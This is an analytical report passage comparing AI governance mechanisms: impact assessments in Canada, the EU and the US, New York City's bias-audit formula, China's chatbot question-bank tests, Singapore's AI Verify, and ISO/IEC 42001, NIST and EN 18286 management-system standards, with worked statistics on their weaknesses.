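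Peer review is a weaker check. It starts at Level II, so a team that scores its system below that level avoids the reviewers who might have questioned the score. Departments also choose their own reviewers, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The 2023 directive called for a review of the system but did not mention the assessment. In the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), officials proposed adding the assessment and its supporting documents to the review. That would make peer review a much better answer to the objection, but only for systems scored at Level II or above.

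### What departments have published

Departments were slow to comply at first. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, written when the directive was still new, cites a Globe and Mail report that departments had submitted only one assessment, from the Treasury Board itself. Kaye counted 22 by August 2024, nearly half of them about systems at the immigration department.

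The government's first AI register, published in November 2025, lists 409 systems in 42 departments and agencies. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that 86% of these were for internal use, which leaves about 57 others. That is more than twice the number of assessments, but it doesn't prove that departments broke the rules, since the count of assessments is 15 months older than the register, and the register includes systems that are still in development or don't make decisions about people. Some internal systems also need an assessment, such as those that help decide whom the government hires.

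Benoit Deshaies, one of the officials who oversee the process, says the quality of the assessments has improved, although he conceded to Kaye that it varies. IT departments often wrote the early ones alone. Deshaies and his colleague Dawn Hall think assessments are better when lawyers and subject specialists take part, and Hall said this had helped at the immigration department. Departments don't have to consult the Secretariat's team, so the least careful departments may also be the least likely to get help.

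The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists peer review and the timing of publication among the directive's challenges. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the 2023 amendments then required departments to publish the assessment and the peer review findings before launch. Under the current guidance, departments should complete one assessment at the start of the design phase and a second before the system goes into use. Only the second has to be public, so outsiders may never find out if the first led a team to redesign its system.

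This makes it hard to say whether assessments have changed or stopped any systems, and Kaye mentions no case in which one did. A department that abandoned a project during design would have no final assessment to publish, so the public record consists mostly of systems that went ahead. Assessments may have prevented some bad projects, but there is no good public evidence of this.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed stronger checks. A senior official in each department would approve the assessment and sign a summary confirming that the system complies with the directive. The Secretariat would receive the summary before launch and publish a yearly overview. Departments would also have to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overruled the system, and use these records to correct problems.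 The Secretariat has adopted at least part of this proposal, since its 2026 guidance requires departments to approve their assessments when they update them. The records of complaints and overrides would be especially useful because they could show whether the original answers in the assessment were right.

### Other impact assessments

Canada is unusual in reducing the assessment to a score that determines the safeguards. The main alternatives rely on written descriptions and judgement.

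| Assessment | Who must do it | Main contents | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal departments | Scored questions on risks and safeguards | The public |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some private deployers of high-risk systems | The use, the people affected, harms, human oversight and complaints | The market surveillance authority, with a public summary for many public bodies |
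| HUDERIA | Nobody, unless a government requires it | Context, consultation, rating of harms and a mitigation plan | Whoever the government or organisation decides |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Nobody, unless a contract or law requires it | The system, its data and setting, benefits, harms and safeguards | Whoever the organisation decides |
| US federal rules | Federal agencies with high-impact AI | Purpose, data, effects, costs, independent review and acceptance of risk | Mainly the agency and the White House budget office |

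Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers, the organisations that use a system, to carry out an impact assessment. Providers have to carry out a separate conformity assessment. Article 27 covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or price their life or health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, the deployer has to describe how it will use the system, how often and for how long, who is likely to be affected, and what specific harms they face. It must also explain who will oversee the system and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It may reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case, or one by the provider.

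The deployer then reports the result to the market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products already on sale or in use, but doesn't need its permission to start using the system. The Spanish consumer organisation CECU thinks this oversight comes too late. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025) calls for authorities to step in before harm occurs, and for ways to challenge an assessment or hold a deployer to account if its system falls short of one. CECU also points out that involving the public requires funding.

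Dutch public bodies have piloted a similar assessment. In its report on the pilots, the Government of the Netherlands (2024) recommended that municipalities with the same algorithm share their work, and that officials clarify how the assessment relates to the many others they have to do. Sharing would save effort, but municipalities can use the same algorithm very differently, so each would still have to examine its own staff and procedures.

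Article 27 was due to apply from August 2026. Matheson's *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act* (2026) reports that the European Parliament approved amendments to the Act on 16 June 2026. Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) says these delay significant duties for high-risk systems, after pressure from industry and doubts that the EU could publish its guidance in time. The delay appears to cover Article 27, since it is one of the duties for high-risk systems. As a result, there is little evidence yet of how deployers will carry out these assessments under the Act.

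The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU, adopted its HUDERIA method in November 2024 to support its treaty on AI. The method assesses a system's risks and impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. An organisation first analyses the context to see whether the system needs closer assessment. It consults the people the system may affect, then rates each possible harm by its scale, the number of people involved, and how reversible and likely it is. It then plans how to prevent or repair the harm, and repeats the process as conditions change. Consultation is more central to HUDERIA than to Canada's assessment, where it is worth 10 of the 77 mitigation points and the unemployment insurance team consulted nobody outside government. But HUDERIA is guidance, and countries that join the treaty may use another method.

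ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, is also voluntary. It advises any organisation that develops or uses AI on when to do an assessment, who should approve it and what to record. The record should cover benefits and harms, and both intended use and foreseeable misuse. The standard suits companies that want certification to ISO/IEC 42001, which requires them to assess the impact of their AI systems. ISO/IEC 42005 does not set a maximum acceptable level of harm, and a company can follow it without showing the result to anyone outside.

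The White House Office of Management and Budget set the US federal rules in its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21. They apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output an agency uses as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, the agency must test it and write an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs and the schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and an official must accept the remaining risk in writing.

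That internal review is closer to the project than Canada's peer review can be, but it applies to every high-impact system and doesn't depend on a score. US agencies had a year to put the required safeguards in place and must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The agency has to report each waiver to the budget office and publish a summary, but it doesn't have to publish the impact assessment.

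## Tests and formulas prescribed by regulators

The organisation that carries out an impact assessment usually chooses whether and how to measure harm. Some regulators instead write the measurement into the rules. New York City prescribes a formula for detecting bias in hiring software. China specifies how many questions to put to a chatbot and what share of its answers must be acceptable.

### New York City's bias audit

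Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it uses the tool. Enforcement began in July 2023. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

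The law applies to software that replaces human judgement or "substantially" assists it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, reads this narrowly. The software's output has to be the only thing the employer considers, count for more than any other criterion, or be used to overrule conclusions that the employer reached in other ways. An employer that gives a CV score and an interview equal weight therefore doesn't need an audit, even if a low score ruins an applicant's chances.

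The auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The city keeps no list of approved auditors. The vendor may arrange the audit, but the employer is responsible if nobody does one. Auditors normally have to use records of real applicants. They may use test data if there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, but the department hasn't defined that phrase.

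### The impact ratio

The formula uses each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool selects. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

Suppose a tool picks 400 of 1,000 men and 240 of 800 women for interviews. The selection rates are 0.40 and 0.30, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of sex and race, such as Black women. If the tool scores people instead of picking them, the auditor uses the scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants.

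American employers usually compare such ratios with 0.8, following the four-fifths rule of 1978. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of another's, the process may be having a disparate impact, meaning that it disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it to. The women's ratio of 0.75 is below that threshold. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how the New York law worked in its first months, describes the rule as a convention that can prompt an investigation but doesn't settle whether anyone broke the law. US employment officials have also warned against judging fairness by this rule alone, according to Andrews in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*.

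Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, whether 0.8 or any other value. According to the department's guidance, the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating this law, though it might well be violating federal, state or city laws against discrimination.

The ratio also doesn't show how much data it is based on. Suppose a smaller employer's tool picks 10 of 25 men and 3 of 10 women. The rates are again 0.40 and 0.30 and the ratio is again 0.75, but if the tool had picked one more woman, the ratio would have been 1.00. The usual approximation for a ratio of two rates gives a 95% interval of about 0.26 to 2.17, so the data are consistent with a tool that strongly favours men or one that strongly favours women. With 1,800 applicants, the interval is about 0.66 to 0.85. That is good evidence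 that the tool selects women at a lower rate than men, but it isn't enough to establish whether the underlying ratio is below 0.8.

The city's own example of an audit, which covers 168 people, includes some very small groups. One consists of four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, three of whom scored above the median. Their rate of 75% ties for the highest of any group. If the fourth man had also scored above the median, the group's rate would have been 100%, and that one person would have lowered the ratio for white men from 0.47 to 0.35. Auditors may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but these four men make up 2.4%.

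### What the ratio leaves out

The required calculations cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool that rejected every applicant over 50 could have perfect ratios. The formula also doesn't measure whether the tool picks suitable people, so software that chose at random would have near-perfect ratios on a large enough sample.

The ratio depends on how many people the tool lets through. At selection rates of 40% and 30% the ratio is 0.75, but at 80% and 70% it is 0.875, although the gap is ten percentage points in both cases. An employer that wanted a higher ratio could lower the tool's cut-off and have its recruiters, whose decisions the audit doesn't test, reject more of the applicants.

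Scores cause a different problem, because the scoring rate measures only how many people in each group score above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00, even if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers and they are all men.

Vendors can also pool records from several employers, and an employer may rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its data or has never used the tool before. Suppose a tool picks 250 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women at one company, and 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women at a smaller one. The smaller company's ratio is 0.50, but it may publish the pooled ratio, which is about 0.92. The companies don't have to be hiring for similar jobs. Pooling helps with small samples, but an audit that gave both ratios would be much more informative.

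### What employers posted

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers in October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began. They searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, for audit reports and notices to applicants. The researchers checked the findings and wrote to the employers to ask what the students had missed. They ended up with audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted a report.

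These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software, some may have used it in a way that the law doesn't cover, and some may have sent their notices by email. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds nothing posted can't tell whether the employer was supposed to post anything. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about, for example, warehouse or restaurant jobs.

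NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) reports that, according to Ben Fichter, whose company ConductorAI audits hiring software, many employers were claiming the law doesn't cover tools that don't entirely replace human decisions. The published definition also covers tools that only outweigh every other criterion. But an outsider can't check whether a score outweighs an interview, because that depends on what happens inside the company.

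Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that employers posted were below 0.8. This may be because most of the tools have little effect on these groups, but there are reasons to doubt it. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed people in the audit industry, some of whom thought that many or even most tools on the market have ratios below 0.8. Several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. *Null Compliance* also mentions an employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

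An employer could rationally keep a bad result private. The researchers put the highest possible fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more. Anyone who wants to bring such a case can use a published low ratio as evidence. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, so employers probably have less to fear from federal regulators than they did during the study, although rejected applicants can still sue.

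### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

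The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits, and it found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations in the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public postings. The department had a formal procedure for such reviews and could have asked the city's technology office for help, but it had hardly used either.

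The department replied that it saw no sign of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to fix the handling of complaints, check whether companies renew their audits each year, and sometimes ask for a demonstration of the software. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about. That leaves the biggest problem unsolved, because applicants who don't know that software rejected them are unlikely to complain.

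Enforcement may be getting tougher. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has more money and staff and a new research division, and that algorithmic decisions are one of its priorities.

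### China's question banks

China tests what generative AI services say to the public. Companies whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people must assess the services for safety and file them with the authorities. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, sets out the tests. The sales listing *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) describes it as "recommended", but the standard's introduction says that it supports filing and registration, so companies have a strong reason to follow it. Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and other companies that sell such services helped draft the standard.

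The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups. Eight are violations of what it calls socialist core values, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of other people's rights such as privacy, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

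The company builds three banks of questions, updates them at least once a month, and draws random samples from them.

| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of what the model produces | 2,000 questions | 1,000 for people to check and 1,000 for software to check | At least 90% free of all 31 risks in each check |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
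| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The main question bank needs at least 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 on every other risk. Only the 90% figure is in the body of the standard. The bank sizes, samples and refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference", so a company may have some freedom to test differently. Under the same appendix, when people check a random sample of at least 4,000 training data items, at least 96% must be acceptable.

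The standard applies mainly to service providers, which are to repeat their in-house assessment after major updates. Regulators and outside evaluators can use the same methods as a reference. A company can therefore support its filing with its own test, and the authorities can run another if they doubt the result.

The pair of refusal tests is well designed. A model that refused every question would pass the first two tests but fail the third, and it would be useless to the public. The questions a model should answer include ones about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't deal with political risk simply by making its model avoid politics.

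### What a 90% pass rate can show

The pass mark applies to the whole sample, so good results on some risks can offset terrible results on others. Suppose the bank has 2,000 questions, of which 50 concern the promotion of terrorism. A random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. If the model promotes terrorism in all 25 answers but passes every other question, it scores 97.5%. It could fail every question on four such risks and still reach 90%. The refusal test might not catch the problem either. If 20 of the 500 questions in that bank concern terrorism, a sample of 300 will include about 12, and a model that answers all 12 but refuses the rest scores 96%. Someone reading the transcripts would surely notice, but the model would still meet the pass marks. Setting a minimum score for each risk would fix this, but the samples would have to be larger, since a dozen questions are too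 few to measure a rate well.

The result also depends on who writes the questions. A company can fill its bank with crude requests that any model would handle and still meet the minimum numbers. The standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retesting it. If the company uses the same questions for training and for the final test, the score will be too high. Monthly updates help if the new questions differ from the old ones.

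A model that passes may still produce a lot of unacceptable content. If a service answered ten million questions a day as risky as those in the test, a 10% failure rate would mean a million unacceptable answers a day. Ordinary users mostly ask harmless questions, so the real number should be much lower, but the test can't show how much lower. Filters may also catch some of the unacceptable answers, because the 90% pass rate applies to the model's output before any other processing.

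"Safety" here largely means what the Chinese government considers acceptable to publish. The 31 risks do not explicitly include help with hacking or building weapons, although the entry for other content prohibited by law could cover both. Another government may therefore disagree about whether a Chinese model that passes is safe or one that fails is harmful. In a note to its English translation of the standard, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wonders how enforceable the stricter measures are while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so often.

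### Singapore's AI Verify

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched AI Verify, a voluntary testing framework with accompanying software, in 2022. A year later, the authority made the software open source and set up the AI Verify Foundation to develop the software with companies.

AI Verify combines process checks with technical tests. In the process checks, a company answers questions about how it manages the system, such as who is accountable for it and how people can oversee it, and cites documents that support its answers. The technical tests measure fairness, robustness and how much each input affects the output. The first version of the software worked on models that sort cases into categories or predict a number, and the AI Verify Foundation released a separate toolkit for testing language models in 2024. The company can run everything on its own computers and decide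 whether to show anyone the report. AI Verify has no overall pass mark, and Singapore's authorities don't guarantee that a tested system is safe or unbiased.

For a CV screener, the process checks could cover things that New York's ratio leaves out, such as whether a recruiter can overrule the software. But a company can withhold bad results without breaking any rule.

In 2025 the foundation ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, and each pair worked out what to test. The foundation reported that the risks worth testing depended heavily on the use, that hardly any participants had suitable test data at the start, and that testers often had to examine the steps inside an application as well as its final output. It also advised caution in using one AI model to mark another's answers. The participants were volunteers, so the pilot does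 not show how a reluctant company would behave. Still, if every application needs its own test, a regulator will struggle to write one formula for all of them.

### When a fixed formula is worth having

| | New York City | China | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rules fix | The formula and the groups to compare | Risks, numbers of questions and pass marks | A menu of tests and process checks |
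| Who tests | An independent auditor | The company, with regulators able to use the same tests | The company, or a tester it chooses |
| Pass mark | None | 90% overall, with separate refusal rates | None overall |
| Who sees the result | The public | The authorities, as part of a filing | Whoever the company chooses |

A fixed formula makes it much easier to check somebody else's work. *Null Compliance* could analyse 386 ratios together only because every auditor had to calculate the same thing. The Comptroller's staff could compare a posted report with a list of what the rules require and find faults the department had missed. Doing the same with Canada's written impact assessments would take far more judgement. A fixed formula also makes it harder for a company to pick whichever fairness measure its product does well on.

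Two employers with the same ratio may have had very different applicants, or selected very different shares of them, so the ratios can't be used to rank their tools. Companies also know the formula in advance, so they can improve the number without treating anyone more fairly. A pass mark makes this more tempting. New York has no official one, but the four-fifths rule probably has a similar effect, since an employer's lawyers will look for a ratio of at least 0.8 anyway.

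Most of New York's trouble so far has come from letting employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, without having to tell anyone what they decided. A better formula would not have changed the answer of the 23 employers that said they were exempt. The city could require every employer that uses hiring software to state publicly whether it considers the software covered, and why. Inspectors would then have a statement to check against the company's records.

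The statistical weaknesses would be even easier to fix. Employers already have to publish the number of applicants in each group and their selection rates, so anyone can calculate how uncertain a ratio is. The city could require employers to print the uncertainty interval next to the ratio, and to show their own figures alongside the pooled ones. An employer that selected three of ten women would then have to publish a ratio of 0.75 with a range from 0.26 to 2.17, which few readers would take as proof of bias or fairness.

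## Certification of an organisation's management system

A management-system standard sets requirements for the organisation behind an AI system, whereas New York's formula and China's question banks test what the system does. The requirements cover matters such as who is responsible for the organisation's AI, how the organisation looks for risks and what it does when something goes wrong. The main standard of this kind for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It has the same structure as the older standards ISO 9001, for quality, and ISO/IEC 27001, for information security, so a company that already follows either has much of the groundwork in place.

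### What ISO/IEC 42001 asks for

If the company that makes the CV-screening software wants a certificate, it first has to decide the scope of its management system, meaning which AI systems, departments and places are covered. It might include the CV screener but leave out a chatbot that another team is building. The compliance company Speeki suggests that a narrow scope may suit a company that is just starting, since it can be widened later.

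The scope of the management system affects how the rest of the standard applies. In ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the text of ISO/IEC 42001, "organization" means only the part of a larger body that is inside the scope, and "top management" means the people who run that part. If the scope covers only the CV-screening division, the head of that division counts as top management, and the chief executive of the parent company may have no duties under the standard.

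Top management adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibilities and provides staff and money. The company then assesses its AI risks, decides how to deal with them and assesses how its systems could affect people. ISO/IEC define risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad. For the CV company, losing a big customer and rejecting suitable applicants are both risks in this sense. The separate impact assessment is partly meant to make the company consider effects on other people as well as on itself.

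An annex lists 38 controls the company can use to deal with these risks. According to the online summary *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI Management System)*, they fall under nine headings: policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the life cycle of AI systems, data, information for interested parties, use, and third parties. A company doesn't have to adopt all 38. As Mohandas explains in a guide for the group Women in CyberSecurity, it must write a statement of applicability that justifies each control it includes or leaves out. For example, a company that buys a finished model could leave out some of the controls on development, and an auditor could ask whether its reasons make sense.

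The standard lets each organisation choose its methods. ISO/IEC write that it "avoids specific guidance on management processes" and that organisations can combine other standards, accepted frameworks and their own experience. Two organisations can therefore meet the same requirement with very different risk assessments, one much more thorough than the other.

The company also has to monitor its AI systems, carry out internal audits and have top management review the results. The internal auditor can be an employee or a hired outsider. When the company finds a nonconformity, which is a failure to meet a requirement, it has to correct both the failure and its cause. For example, if an internal audit finds that a team released a new version of the CV screener without testing it for bias, the company has to test that version, find out why nobody tested it before release, and change its release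 process so that this doesn't happen again.

### The certification audit

Certification audits have two stages. In the first, the auditor reads the company's documents, including the statement of applicability, the impact assessments and the internal audit report, and judges whether the company is ready. In the second, the auditor checks whether the company does what its documents describe. Sensiba's *ISO/IEC 42001*, an accounting firm's guide for companies that want a certificate, puts the first stage in the fifth month of the project and the second in months six to eight. The company spends the earlier months defining the scope, writing policies and auditing itself.

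Second-stage auditors interview staff, watch them work and read records, on site or partly by video. They can't read everything, so they take samples. Suppose the CV company has adapted its software for 100 customers and written an impact assessment for each, and ten of the assessments are seriously deficient. An auditor who reads ten at random has about a 33% chance of missing all the deficient ones. Reading 25 would reduce that to about 5%. Auditors usually pick their samples by judgement, which works better than random sampling if they choose the riskiest systems and worse if the company steers them towards its best files.

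The auditor classifies each nonconformity as major or minor. A major one casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its purpose, as when a company has never carried out an internal audit. One missing signature would normally be minor. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, the certifier has to verify that the company has corrected any major nonconformities before it grants a certificate. For minor ones, it only needs an acceptable plan for correcting them. The people who carried out the audit can't decide whether to grant the certificate.

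The certificate lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which covers only part of the management system, and carries out a fuller audit before renewing the certificate. It can also make a special visit, for example after a serious complaint, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate or reduce its scope.

An AI company may release several new models between the auditor's yearly visits. The certificate stays valid because it covers how the company manages changes, not any particular model. The auditor may not look at how the company handled a new model until long after customers have started using it.

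### Rules for the certifiers

A certifier is paid by its clients and could make certification much easier for them by sending auditors who know little about AI or by cutting the visit short. In July 2025 ISO and IEC published *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (ISO/IEC 42006), which adds to the general rules for certifiers in ISO/IEC 17021-1. Quinn reported that BSI, itself a certifier, said the new rules would help to avoid a "wild west" of unchecked vendors. ISO/IEC 42001 was about a year and a half old by then, so the first certifiers had to work without these rules.

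Conflict-of-interest rules bar a certifier from advising its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and from carrying out their internal audits. ISO/IEC specifically forbid getting around this by calling the work an "inspection" or "assessment". A certifier can teach a public course if it gives only generic, publicly available information, and it can visit a client before the audit to settle the scope and check whether the client is ready. During the audit, it can point out possible improvements but can't recommend specific solutions.

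ISO/IEC 42006 also sets requirements for auditors' technical knowledge and for the length of audits. A compulsory annex covers audit time, and another annex gives nine pages of example calculations. The rules on audit time make it harder for a certifier to win business by offering an unusually short audit. Certifiers also need insurance, or something equivalent, in proportion to their clients' turnover, to cover damage that results from a client's failure to meet ISO/IEC 42001. This is not product liability insurance, so it isn't meant to compensate applicants whom a certified company's software wrongly rejected.

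Accreditation bodies examine certifiers against ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006, and CEN-CENELEC also lists ISO/IEC 17011 as a standard for the accreditation bodies themselves. Since ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, a firm can issue certificates without being accredited. Someone who receives a certificate should therefore check whether the firm that issued it is accredited, and by which body.

### What a certificate shows

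A certificate means that the auditors, judging from their samples, found that the management system within the stated scope met the requirements. ISO and IEC make the fairly modest claim that an organisation that meets the requirements "can generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability" for its role with AI.

The standard sets no minimum for accuracy, fairness or safety, and the company chooses its own objectives. Suppose the CV company aims for 85% accuracy and finds that its latest version gets only 78%. If it records the shortfall, looks for the cause and plans a fix, it could well keep its certificate, because that is the response the standard calls for. Its customers would meanwhile be using software that is wrong 22% of the time. Another company could have an excellent model and fail an audit because it keeps poor records.

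Even so, a certificate can be useful to a buyer. A company that never measures accuracy wouldn't notice the drop to 78%, and one with no process for correcting problems might notice it and do nothing. The buyer still needs test results for the product. ISO/IEC 42006 allows a certifier of AI products to reuse a management-system certificate to avoid checking the same things twice, but certifying the product is a separate process.

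Several large AI companies have ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024 for four of its services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. The certificate gave no evidence about how Amazon managed its other AI products. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced an accredited certificate in January 2025. It shows that an outside body examined how Anthropic manages AI, but not that a given Claude model is safe, since the standard has no threshold for dangerous capabilities and no rule on when to withhold a model.

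### The NIST framework

Many American organisations use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023, instead of or alongside ISO/IEC 42001. The framework has four parts, called functions. "Govern" covers policies, responsibilities and the organisation's culture. "Map" means working out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. "Measure" means testing and tracking those risks, and "Manage" means deciding which ones to deal with and how.

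Much of NIST's framework overlaps with ISO/IEC 42001, but the framework is voluntary guidance. It lists desirable outcomes, such as that an organisation understands and documents the laws that apply to its AI, and lets each organisation choose which outcomes to work on. It doesn't prescribe how much risk is acceptable. NIST doesn't certify anyone against it, and an auditor would first have to turn the outcomes into definite requirements. A consultant can still review a company and call it "aligned" with the framework, but how much that means depends on which outcomes the consultant checked and how strictly.

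This freedom may help a company that wants to improve, because it can start with its most dangerous system and doesn't have to produce records just to satisfy an auditor. It is much less useful to a customer choosing between two suppliers.

### The European standard

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system, and EN 18286 is the standard for this. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, and announced its publication later that month in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the EU's Official Journal cited it, so providers that follow it are now presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives October as the publication date, probably because of that citation.

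European standards bodies can adopt international standards, but the European Commission decided not to ask for ISO/IEC 42001 to serve this purpose. Its *General FAQ* explains that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 don't match the quality management system that the Act requires. The Commission's Joint Research Centre had also advised that standards for the Act must prioritise risks to individuals' health, safety and fundamental rights.

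The draft of EN 18286 that CEN-CENELEC circulated in October 2025 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and harm as damage to people's health or rights, to property or to the environment. Losing a customer is therefore not a risk under the draft, though details may have changed in the final text. When rights are at stake, the provider has to consider how many people the system could harm, whether the harm can be undone, and whether it would fall on children or others who are particularly exposed. The draft has the provider maintain its management system "in order to protect health, safety and fundamental rights", whereas ISO/IEC 42001 is meant to help an organisation use AI responsibly "in pursuing its objectives".

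ISO/IEC 42001 does require an impact assessment and ask the organisation to consider other people's expectations, so a conscientious company could protect applicants just as well under either standard. But the European standard gives a less conscientious company less room to put its own interests first.

But the draft defines "quality" as compliance with regulatory requirements, and notes that this differs from ISO 9001, where quality includes meeting customers' expectations. Under the draft's definition, a CV screener could be of high quality even if recruiters found it useless, and a harm that the law doesn't cover wouldn't count against the product's quality. The draft suggests consulting people whom the system may affect as one optional way for providers to check whether safeguards for those people's rights work.

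| | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for | Any organisation that provides or uses AI | Any organisation that develops or uses AI | Providers of AI systems, mainly high-risk ones |
| Main aim | Responsible use of AI in pursuit of the organisation's objectives | Better management of AI risk | Compliance with the AI Act, to protect health, safety and rights |
| Who chooses the goals | The organisation | The organisation | Mostly the law |
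| What it offers outsiders | A certificate, if the organisation wants one | No official certificate | Evidence that the provider meets its legal duty |

EN 18286, the European standard for a provider's quality system, deals more directly with the AI systems themselves than ISO/IEC 42001 does. The provider has to define which AI systems its quality system covers and have a strategy for meeting the Act's requirements for them, including those on data, human oversight and accuracy. The draft also covers changes to a system, suppliers, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Other European standards will deal with accuracy and robustness, but these were still in development in October 2026. CEN and CENELEC had already missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

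### Evidence from older standards

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for anyone to know whether certified companies make better AI. Researchers have studied quality and environmental management standards for much longer. The main difficulty in these studies is that companies volunteer for certification. If well-run companies are more likely to apply, certified companies will look better even if certification changes nothing.

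*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) matched companies in California that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not, nearly 1,000 in all. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and the survivors' sales, employment and wages grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries didn't. Matching can only account for differences that the researchers could observe, so some of the advantage may come from better managers, who are hard to identify in company records.

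Faster growth also doesn't prove that a company's work has improved. In *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (2006), Ann Terlaak and Andrew King followed American factories for 11 years. They too found that factories grew faster after certification, but operational improvements didn't explain the growth. The effect was larger where buyers had more trouble learning about suppliers, which suggests that much of the benefit came from having a certificate to show. Buyers of AI often have the same trouble, so an AI company could gain customers from a certificate without improving its products.

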